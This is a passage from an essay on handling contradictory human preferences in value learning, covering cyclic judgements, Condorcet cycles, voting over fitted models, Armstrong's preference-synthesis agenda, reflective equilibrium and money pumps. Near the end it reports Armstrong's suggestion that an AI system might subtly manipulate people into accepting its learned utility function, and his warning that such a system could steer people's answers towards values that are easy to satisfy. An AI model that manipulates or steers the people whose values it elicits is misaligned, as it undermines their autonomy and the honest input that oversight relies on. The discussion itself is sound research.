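A pure cycle is worse. Suppose the judge in the kidney example picks Ben over Ada, Carl over Ben and Ada over Carl, each 90% of the time. Every patient wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so all three utilities are 0, as they would be if the judge tossed a coin. The function predicts that the judge is indifferent between the patients, when the judge has a strong preference in every pair.

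The remainder is the part of the judgements that the utilities don't capture, and Jiang and colleagues use its size as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In the example that ran from one person's agony to trillions of headaches, people compared only neighbouring outcomes and the first outcome with the last. No three outcomes had all been compared with each other, so a search for three-way cycles would find nothing. But the Hodge decomposition would show that more than 99% of the squared signal is cyclic, so the fitted ranking of the 45 outcomes is close to meaningless.

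Contradictions sometimes make only part of a ranking unreliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers whose preferences form cycles among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles. Nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first, so the ranking is reliable between the groups but not within them.

### Telling noise from a real cycle

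Researchers disagree about what usually makes up the cyclic part. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats it as mainly noise and outliers, and uses it to find bad answers. Jiang and colleagues think it may be an inherent feature of the preferences.

Random errors tend to end up in the cyclic part. With 100 options there are 4,950 log-odds, one per pair. The utilities account for 99 independent numbers and the cyclic part for the other 4,851. If every log-odds contains an independent error of the same typical size, about 98% of the squared error will be in the cyclic part. Fitting a utility function therefore filters out most of the noise, and a large cyclic part may be mostly noise if there are few answers per pair.

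We can check by comparing the cyclic part with the sampling error. In the worked example, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, but a utility function requires them to add up to 0. If 100 different people judged each pair, the standard error of this sum would be about 0.38, so chance is unlikely to produce a sum this large. With only 10 people per pair, the standard error would be about 1.2, and chance could easily produce a sum of 1.6.

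More answers can show that an inconsistency is real, but they won't remove it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit finds the closest approximation to people's preferences that the model allows. If the preferences don't fit the model, extra data will only estimate that approximation more precisely.

Some recent models also estimate the cyclic part. The model in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) separates cycles that measured features of the pairs can explain from the rest. It also gives a probability that the options have an overall order, meaning that whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time.

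*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic part to a reward model for chatbots. In the simplest version, each option has a utility and a position on a clock face, and gets a bonus against options a little further clockwise. If we put A at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, and scale the bonus to 0.53, A gets a bonus against B, B against C and C against A. Adding these bonuses to the differences in utility reproduces all three log-odds exactly.

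An earlier model had only the clock. Huang and colleagues prove that such a model can't always represent an option that beats every member of a cycle, such as a fourth patient whom the judge would put ahead of Ada, Ben and Carl. Their combined model beat both the clock model and Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge chatbot responses. When built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it, it won by 1.23%, a modest gain that may not carry over to moral dilemmas. Okahara and colleagues tested their model on simulations and on contests for dominance between animals.

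### Cycles that nobody holds

Pooling people's answers can create a cycle even if everyone is perfectly consistent. Suppose three members of a hospital committee have to choose between three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Emil | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Faye | 15 | 1 | 5 |

One member cares only about years of life and ranks the patients Dora, Emil, Faye. Another cares only about dependents and ranks them Emil, Faye, Dora. The third cares only about waiting time and ranks them Faye, Dora, Emil. Two of the three prefer Dora to Emil, two prefer Emil to Faye, and two prefer Faye to Dora.

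This is called a Condorcet cycle. The pooled log-odds are 0.69 for each of these preferences, so all three fitted utilities are equal, and they would stay equal if we surveyed a thousand more people of each kind.

Condorcet cycles are easy to produce by chance. If three people rank three options at random, a cycle appears one time in 18. If they rank 300 options at random, we can split the options into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one contains a cycle is over 99%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for rankings drawn from the Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. With three or more people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. The paper also proves that a utility function can match every majority preference exactly when there are no such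 cycles.

People's rankings agree with each other much more than random rankings do, so cycles should be rarer among them. A cycle may also involve only options that nobody would choose. A system choosing the best of thousands of plans has a problem only if the cycle is at or near the top.

Pooled data also don't show whether a cycle comes from one person's judgements or from disagreement between people. Jiang and colleagues note that one person who uses several criteria can produce the same kind of cycle as a group. The committee's cycle reflects disagreement between people and may call for a fair compromise, whereas a single judge's cycle may mean that the judge should reconsider a verdict.

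*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result by Qin and colleagues, who showed that pairwise comparisons from a mixed group can't reveal which kinds of people it contains. Suppose half of one population ranks three options ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so single comparisons from anonymous people can't distinguish the two, but asking each person to rank all three options would.

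### A vote among modelled people

If pooled answers hide disagreement, researchers can fit a separate function to each person and let the functions vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people. They proposed it as a last resort, for cases where a self-driving car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. The system has four steps:

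1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a Thurstone model to each person's choices, with utility as a weighted sum of 23 features.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The third step saves time, because a car with failed brakes can't consult 1.3 million models. It also reduces the fourth step to picking the outcome with the highest average utility. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under the summary model, a voting rule will accept this outcome as long as the rule treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support.

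The voting rules agree because of the model, so their agreement is little evidence about the voters. Real voters can form a Condorcet cycle, and the choice of rule may then decide the winner. The summary model gives each outcome a single utility, so it can't represent a cycle, and the averaging removes any cycle among the voters before the vote takes place.

Averaging weights also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because a Thurstone model gives them weights further from zero. Suppose two people have a weight of 0.5 on sparing passengers, and a third, who almost always spares pedestrians, has a weight of −2. The average is about −0.33, so the system spares the pedestrians, although two of the three people prefer to spare the passengers.

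Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with the winners of a vote among a sample of the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well the summary model represents the individual models, not how well those models match real people. But they are some evidence that Condorcet cycles are rare here. A cycle among three outcomes must contradict any ranking on at least one of its three pairs, so if only 1.8% of pairs contradict the summary ranking, at most about 5% of random triples can contain a cycle.

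The individual models are rough, because each person gave only about 14 answers. In simulations with ten features, a vote based on fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each of 20 people gave 30 answers, and 92.4% when they each gave 100. The researchers cite a food donation project in Pittsburgh where many participants answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

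They also accept that visitors to the Moral Machine may be poorly informed or hasty, but believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out when they combine the models. It will if people's mistakes are unrelated, but if haste pushes most people towards the same wrong answer, the average will contain that mistake.

### The voting rule inside an ordinary fit

Researchers who pool everyone's answers are using a voting rule too, whether or not they intend to. Siththaranjan and colleagues study the effects of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the function. Examples include who is answering, their instructions, and their mood. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

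Suppose people compare three rules for allocating kidneys: a queue, a lottery, and priority for the youngest. Sixty percent rank the queue first, then the lottery, then priority for the youngest. The other 40% rank the lottery first, then priority for the youngest, then the queue.

| Rule | Wins against queue | Wins against lottery | Wins against youngest first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
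| Queue | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lottery | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Youngest first | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The fitted function ranks the lottery highest, even though a majority prefers the queue to both the lottery and the youngest-first rule. If the researchers drop the youngest-first rule, which is nobody's first choice, the function ranks the queue above the lottery. A moral conclusion can therefore depend on which unpopular options the survey included.

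People can also exploit the rule. If the queue's supporters dishonestly put the lottery last, its average falls to 40%, and the queue wins.

Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose we can compare utilities between people, and the queue's supporters give utilities of 10 to the queue, 1 to the lottery and 0 to youngest first, while everyone else gives them 0, 2 and 1. The average utilities are 6 for the queue, 1.4 for the lottery and 0.4 for youngest first. The majority verdict on every pair agrees with these averages, but the fitted function still ranks the lottery highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers.

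They give a more practical example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not hear about a grant for low-income students, so the fitted function scores mentioning it low. The mention takes most students a few seconds to read, but it could determine whether a poorer student can afford college.

They propose learning a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful chatbot response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A standard utility function trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful response higher than the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new method cut this to 13.4% by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell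 from 68.2% to 66.2%.

A wide range of utilities shows that something is making the answers differ, which a single utility would hide. But using a range doesn't remove every contradiction. Another version represents each option's range as a bell curve and always predicts that most people will prefer the option with the higher mean, so it can't reproduce a Condorcet cycle.

### Errors that point the same way

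Averaging also fails when most people make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of people would choose A if they thought carefully, but the wording of the question leads 60% to choose B. The majority of 101 answers will then be wrong about 98% of the time, and a larger survey is even more likely to give the wrong result.

To correct for mistakes in people's judgements, a learner has to separate those mistakes from what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair of functions. The reward function represents what the person values, and the planner, which includes all of the person's biases, turns those values into actions. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, which many different pairs can produce.

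Moral verdicts are a kind of behaviour, so the same problem applies to them. Suppose someone approves of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. At least four explanations fit:

| What the person values | How the person reaches a verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer deaths, and not using people as a means | Judges both cases correctly |
| Only fewer deaths | Judges the switch correctly, but squeamishness distorts the footbridge verdict |
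| The exact opposite of the first row | Always approves of whatever is worst by their own standards |
| Nothing | Gives these answers regardless |

More verdicts wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann find that it remains even when the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually resolve this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. The proof's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule out the last two rows, even though they look contrived. In the proof, an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

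Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. But that program needs only a few extra lines to become a bad explanation. One bad explanation is that the person values doing whatever they do, and always succeeds. Another reverses both parts of the correct explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and always does the opposite of what they want. This adds little more than two minus signs to the correct explanation.

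These bad explanations are therefore among the simplest available, or about as simple as the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to describe every bias in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The correct explanation would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

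The proof depends on a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct explanation is the shortest program. It also doesn't show that learning values is impossible. People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions about what counts as a sensible preference or a mistake, and argue that a learner needs them too.

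Building such assumptions into a learner can work in simple cases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that allows for two failings, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay increases. If a reward is divided by one plus the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. The same person will therefore plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one when day 30 comes.

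In one example from Evans and colleagues, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that treats every departure from the person's preferences as random noise infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program also uses the person's route, since on one occasion they seem to be heading for the café until they pass a doughnut shop. It gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Human volunteers who were shown similar routes also favoured explanations based on temptation.

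This doesn't contradict the proof, because the researchers decided in advance that temptation is a failing. Someone who thinks people's true preferences are the ones they have in the moment could use the same routes to conclude that the person really wants doughnuts and makes unrealistic plans.

With moral verdicts, it is often harder to agree on what counts as a mistake. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the log-odds of choosing the certain option were 0.94 when the question described lives saved and −1.27 when it described deaths, a difference of 2.21. A learner could model this difference as a bias, but that would require an assumption about which wording distorts people's judgement. If the lives-saved wording is neutral, 72% of people favour the certain option. If the deaths wording is neutral, only 22% do. If both distort equally in opposite directions, the corrected figure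 is 46%, close to indifference. Surveying a million people would give a very precise estimate of the difference, but it wouldn't show which of the three corrections to use.

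## How could a procedure decide which judgements to revise?

If someone favours the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other, and the learner can't tell which wording misled them, a researcher can show them both answers and ask which one they want to keep. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, revised his own choices in this way. Some of his choices between gambles had broken one of his own axioms, so he changed a choice, and in 1954 he wrote that he had corrected an error.

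### Do people revise when they see the conflict?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as Savage did. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six general rules for choosing between gambles. One was transitivity. Another, the menu rule, was that anyone who picks P from P, Q and R should also pick P when only P and Q are available. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves. About 85% adopted each of the six rules, while about 10% adopted each of a set of reversed rules.

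Next, participants chose between gambles that had produced violations in earlier research. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers then showed each person every conflict between their rules and their choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were:

| Response to a conflict | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41 conflicts) |
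| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 17% |
| Changed both, or were still inconsistent | 3% | 12% |

Participants weren't just deferring to whatever rule they were shown. They never changed their choices to fit the reversed version of transitivity, and they dropped that rule in half of the 22 conflicts that involved it.

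Later evidence is more mixed. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People were clearly more willing to follow the sensible rule than its reverse only for transitivity and the menu rule. In a new online experiment with 451 people, participants who adopted the menu rule and then broke it changed their choices to fix an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. But 51% of participants adopted the reversed rule, so many of them may not have been paying much attention.

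This is fairly good news for value learning, because people seem most willing to follow the two rules that matter most for ranking outcomes. Transitivity rules out cycles, and the menu rule rules out reversals caused by decoys, like those in the hurricane experiment. Support is weaker for the independence axiom, which a system needs for ranking gambles. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, which starts from abstract rules, with that of Humphrey and Kruse, who confront participants directly. According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse found that people kept violating independence even after hearing Savage's argument for it.

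People whose choices violate independence may reject the principle, or they may not see how it applies to those choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) try to rule out misunderstanding by breaking each contradiction into steps small enough to be self-evident before asking people to reconsider.

None of these gambles involved morality. Horne, Powell and Hummel studied a conflict between a moral principle and a verdict in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). Most people agree that in life-or-death situations we should always take whatever means are necessary to save the most lives. Most also think that a surgeon shouldn't kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. The researchers had 195 people judge six short stories and then rate several statements, including the principle. For one group, the last story was the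 surgeon case.

That group agreed with the principle less than the control group. About six hours later, 67 people came back and rated it again without rereading the surgeon case. Among them, the difference between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 later. A difference of 0.59 means that a random member of the control group would rate the principle higher than a random member of the other group about 66% of the time.

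Nobody had pointed out the contradiction or asked participants to resolve it. Six hours is long enough that a passing mood is an unlikely explanation, but we can't tell whether the change lasted for weeks.

In the experiment on gambles, people left many conflicts alone, but when they resolved one, they usually kept the rule and changed the choice. Here people kept the verdict, and support for the principle fell. People may give up whichever they hold less firmly. Few students have deep convictions about gambles worth a few dollars, whereas nearly everyone is sure of their verdict about the surgeon. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

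### Principles or cases?

When a principle conflicts with an intuition, consistency requires us to give up one of them but doesn't determine which, as Fanselow points out in a dissertation on moral method. A rule for resolving contradictions therefore needs some basis besides consistency.

Philosophers disagree about whether to favour the principle or the verdict by default when the two conflict. Lerner et al. (2013) call those who favour the principle generalists and those who favour the verdict particularists. They argue against generalism partly because people often endorse universal statements that are false. For example, people tend to agree that all ducks lay eggs, although male ducks don't. Someone who agrees that we should always save the most lives may likewise mean that we usually should. A learner that took "always" literally would then find a contradiction the person never intended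 between this principle and the surgeon verdict.

Reflective equilibrium, the usual method in moral philosophy, does not fix in advance whether to revise a judgement or a principle when the two conflict. Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic in the 1950s. On his account, we drop any rule that leads to an inference we refuse to accept and any inference that breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with verdicts about cases, looks for principles that account for them, tests the principles on new cases, and revises the verdicts or the principles until they agree.

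*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* describes someone who would divert the trolley but not push the stranger. This person might adopt the principle of saving the most lives without using anyone as a means. They then read that the objection to pushing may come from an evolved aversion to harming people at close range, and decide to push. But the wish to save more lives may also have evolved, as a way of getting help in return, so perhaps they shouldn't trust that either. Brain scans link the objection to pushing with emotion, which seems to count against it, but they then read that emotions can be useful guides. Each argument could change the verdict, so the result depends partly on when the person stops reading.

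Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned reflective equilibrium into a formal model in 2021. In their model, a person has a set of commitments, such as verdicts on cases, and a theory made up of principles. A formula scores each combination of commitments and theory on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much follows from the theory relative to its number of principles, and how well the commitments preserve the person's original ones. A program picks the best theory for the current commitments, adjusts the commitments to suit the theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

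In a simplified version, suppose someone thinks that diverting the trolley is right, but that pushing the stranger and killing the patient for organs are both wrong. We can compare two places where the process might end, using made-up scores for simplicity:

| Final view | Fit | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
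| Always save the most lives, and approve of all three acts | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Save the most lives without using anyone as a means, and keep all three verdicts | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the person keeps all three verdicts and accepts a more complicated principle. If simplicity gets half the weight, the person gives up two verdicts. Both final views are consistent. The choice between principles and cases enters the formal model through the weights, which somebody still has to set.

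### Armstrong's alternative

Stuart Armstrong worries that reflective equilibrium favours simplicity too much. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he points out that very simple preferences are easily in equilibrium, so pushing towards equilibrium could discard things people value. If many different minds ended up with similar values, he would take that as a sign that the method was discarding details of what they started with.

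Armstrong's own proposal, a research agenda from 2019, tries to preserve as many of a person's preferences as possible. It has five main steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, with everything else held fixed, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight for how strongly the person holds it.
2. Sort the preferences by type. Some are about the world, some are about what kind of person to be, and some are meta-preferences, which are about the person's other preferences or how to combine them.
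3. Extend each partial preference to whole worlds. For example, a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
4. Put the preferences on a common scale and combine them by weight, using a default method.
5. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences, or change the method itself.

Armstrong looks for partial preferences in people's mental models because, as he and Mindermann had proved, behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors. He acknowledges that treating these models as the source of preferences is a normative assumption. An AI system would identify these preferences partly by asking people short hypothetical questions that barely disturb their usual state of mind, or by predicting their answers. It wouldn't use long persuasive stories, because they could create new preferences. It would give less weight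 to answers about extreme situations, because people's ordinary concepts may no longer apply there.

The default method mostly adds preferences together, which allows compromises. In Armstrong's example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with violent online games. For preferences about what kind of person to be, such as honest and brave, he suggests something close to taking the minimum. A sum gives 10 for honesty and 0 for courage the same score as 5 for each. A minimum scores the first 0 and the second 5, so extra honesty can't make up for a lack of courage.

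### A meta-preference settles a conflict

Suppose a judge must give a kidney to Gina or Hal. Gina has waited longer, and Hal has no criminal record. The judge's partial preference for longer waits has a weight of 3, and their partial preference against criminal records has a weight of 4. Adding up the weights gives Gina 3 and Hal 4, so Hal gets the kidney.

The judge also has a meta-preference that views about punishment shouldn't influence medical decisions. Armstrong leaves open exactly how much a meta-preference should change a weight, so suppose this one halves the weight on criminal records, from 4 to 2. Gina now wins 3 to 2. If the judge held the meta-preference only weakly and it cut the weight by 10%, Hal would still win 3.6 to 3.

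The judge might have a second meta-preference, for trusting gut reactions, which alone would raise the weight on criminal records by 30%. If we add the two effects, the weight falls by 20%, to 3.2, and Hal wins again. A procedure therefore has to combine the meta-preferences before using them.

The procedure also has to avoid loops. A preference for simple moral principles is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong avoids this by putting meta-preferences in an order, so that each can change only those below it. Higher ones don't automatically override lower ones, so a vague wish to be systematic need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem.

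Armstrong also tried ranking ten Star Wars films. He was sure about the best and the worst, but he had to work out much of the rest by comparing pairs and removing cycles. He thought he would have produced a substantially different order in another mood, and he took this as evidence that people construct such rankings rather than report ones they already have. But he was unsure whether his wish to avoid cycles and his preference for criteria he could defend in public were meta-preferences.

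### Extending preferences to new worlds

Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to whole worlds, and this step drew the strongest objection in the online discussion of the agenda. A commenter replied that they valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. People extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and the commenter didn't see how standard machine learning could replace that.

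Armstrong answered that the difficulty belonged to an earlier part of the agenda, which connects the symbols in people's heads to things in the world. He agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. His answer leaves the problem unsolved, since the agenda still requires someone or something to work out what the concept covers.

A case from the discussion below *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* shows why more data about ordinary life may not help. At present, wanting to be healthy and wanting healthy human organs lead to much the same choices. With more advanced technology, someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep their organs would refuse. Another participant proposed using active learning to ask about cases where plausible extensions of people's current values lead to different choices. Someone replied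 that people's answers about such distant cases are often unprincipled and contradictory.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that contradictory preferences are relatively easy to deal with, and that missing preferences are the hard part. For example, if an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, people may be unsure whether to treat this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as ordinary democratic politics, which they should put up with. They have no partial preference about that exact situation because they have never considered it. He concluded that we should avoid futures where our moral categories stop working.

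His early attempts to write the extension step as mathematics had a similar problem. In one model, a partial preference that ranks three worlds gives them utilities of −2, 0 and 2, and a world that it doesn't mention gets 0. If the preference ranks the worlds in a cycle, they all get the same utility. The judge whose verdicts on Ada, Ben and Carl formed a cycle would therefore count as indifferent, just as in a Bradley-Terry fit.

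A commenter imagined one preference for more social connection in worlds where everyone's basic needs are met, and another for a better safety net in worlds where people live in extreme poverty. The model centres each set of worlds on zero, so the poor worlds get the same average score as the comfortable ones. A third preference, for comfort over poverty, could correct this, but only if the procedure finds it and gives it enough weight. Armstrong later marked the model as obsolete.

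By 2022, Stuart Armstrong's focus had shifted to how an AI system could extend a concept sensibly when circumstances change, for example by deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) discusses this problem, which is much narrower than combining all of a person's values.

### Is there anything to check the result against?

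Another commenter on the agenda argued that human preferences exist only relative to some model of a human, so once the designers have chosen the model and the procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to compare with the result. Armstrong largely agreed, which is why he writes about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. He thinks people have no consistent preferences for the system to discover, so it should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

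It is then hard to say what would count as a mistake. Armstrong answers that the result only has to be adequate, and that people can recognise a disaster. Suppose a system ended all human contact because relationships sometimes cause pain. We can see that most people would hate this, and a very intelligent system should see it too. The sum would also include general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, which would count against such outcomes.

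A critic pointed out that a system's intelligence can't help if a separate procedure produces the utility function before the system receives it. Armstrong clarified that he was assuming the ideal procedure was sound, and arguing only that a clever system could approximate it well enough to avoid obvious disasters. When asked why we should trust the ideal procedure, he referred to the rest of the agenda and said it needed more research. His argument also covers only failures that people would recognise. If a system gave Hal the kidney when the judge's considered view favoured Gina, it would not look like a disaster to anyone.

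*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* questions the use of meta-preferences because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine took them literally. The post also compares the agenda, which has many hand-designed parts, to early image-recognition systems, which gave way to large models with few such parts.

In a related exchange, a commenter worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. But somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and the people who hold them would presumably disagree.

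People may also reject the final function simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects that if an AI system told people what they really preferred, they would almost inevitably disagree. He suggests involving them in the process, and even suggests that the system might subtly manipulate them into accepting the function if it seemed safe. A commenter replies that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. They would have good reason to, because agreement produced by manipulation is not evidence that the function is right.

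### What would people want if they knew more?

Armstrong's method works with a person's current preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would instead use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B goes against his request but gives him what he wants.

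Moral contradictions are harder, because there may be no missing fact that would settle them. Yudkowsky allowed for this by proposing that people's extrapolated wishes should have less influence on what the system does when they are unpredictable or still in conflict. He also proposed that it should take less agreement to stop the system from doing something than to make it act.

Armstrong is wary of this approach. Most people have never been in anything like the situation it describes, and he thinks a person could be persuaded of almost anything in the right situation. He would count the conclusions of an extrapolated self only if the person, in an ordinary frame of mind, wanted their values to be more like that self's.

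In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith raised a further problem, that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values. One version of a person might reflect alone for a year, and another for a thousand years in a community of philosophers. If the two disagree, the person's present values may not determine which version to trust. Carlsmith thinks that people may sometimes have to choose what to value instead of discovering it.

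The result could also depend on the order in which someone considers the cases and arguments. In the population example, someone might agree that A+ is no worse than A and that B is better than A+ before hearing where the argument leads, and so accept that B is better than A. Someone who starts by imagining trillions of lives barely worth living might reject one of those steps. Both could end up with consistent views and an explanation of the other's mistake. Order affects philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases even when they have been told to reflect, but no experiment can test whether it would still do so after a thousand years of reflection.

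A system could simulate many orders and act only on conclusions that nearly all of them share. Suppose that out of 1,000 simulated versions of a person, 990 conclude that torturing people for fun is wrong, and 520 conclude that pushing the stranger is wrong. The system would get almost no guidance about the footbridge dilemma, and its clear guidance about torture would be guidance it hardly needed.

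### Reflection with help from AI

Language models could make reflection more practical by searching thousands of a person's verdicts for conflicts and proposing principles to explain them. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* expresses doubt that people will converge on one morality, and suggests that those who train AI systems should aim for a more coherent version of their own morality. It also supports debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them, because debate resembles the exchange of arguments in reflective equilibrium.

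Matthew Brophy argued in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) that the method can help explain and improve existing training techniques. His main example is Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of written principles. In the basic version, the model revises only its answers, so if a principle led to a terrible verdict, the developers would have to notice and rewrite the principle themselves.

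Greater consistency is also not enough to make a model a good adviser. A model that readily accepts the user's framing, like the one in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, might help people build a tidy theory around whichever verdict they mentioned first.

An assistant could influence which judgements people revise just by choosing what to show them. Armstrong warned that a system that asks about people's values while trying to maximise the function it learns has an incentive to steer their answers towards values that are easy to satisfy. Even without this incentive, an assistant that shows people the surgeon case first will probably make many of them less confident in the principle of saving the most lives. If it starts with the evolutionary explanation of why pushing feels wrong, they may doubt their verdict on the footbridge instead.

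## Does the system need a single consistent utility function?

All the methods so far give up some judgements so that the rest fit one ranking. If a system could act well without a single ranking, it might be able to keep them all. The best-known argument that a system needs a single ranking to act well is the money pump.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who can hold one of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the title is better and the salary only a little lower. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. They start with A, and the dean offers three trades:

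1. The academic pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. They pay $20 to swap C for B.
3. They pay $20 to swap B for A.

The academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over. The preferences of the judge who ranked Ben over Ada, Carl over Ben and Ada over Carl also form a cycle. A system that copied the judge might move a kidney from Ada to Ben to Carl and back to Ada, damaging it slightly with each move.

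An academic who knew about all three offers in advance would avoid the loss by stopping after the first trade and keeping C, because they would see that accepting B leads to paying for A. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the academic with A and end the matter. If the academic refuses, the dean offers a free swap of A for B, and if they refuse that too, a swap of A for C. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that they would take C at the last offer, so at the second they would take B, which they prefer to C. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B. They would rather have A and $20 less, so they pay to keep the contract they already have.

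Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational even if nobody is likely to meet such a dean, because being rational shouldn't depend on which offers happen to come along. The likelihood of such an encounter matters more to someone building a hospital system, but a system that often reconsiders its decisions could cycle through the same options without anyone trying to exploit it.

A single function also gives an answer for options that nobody anticipated. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) oppose building AI around one utility function but accept this advantage. A list of comparisons between whole futures would be enormous and give little guidance on a new choice.

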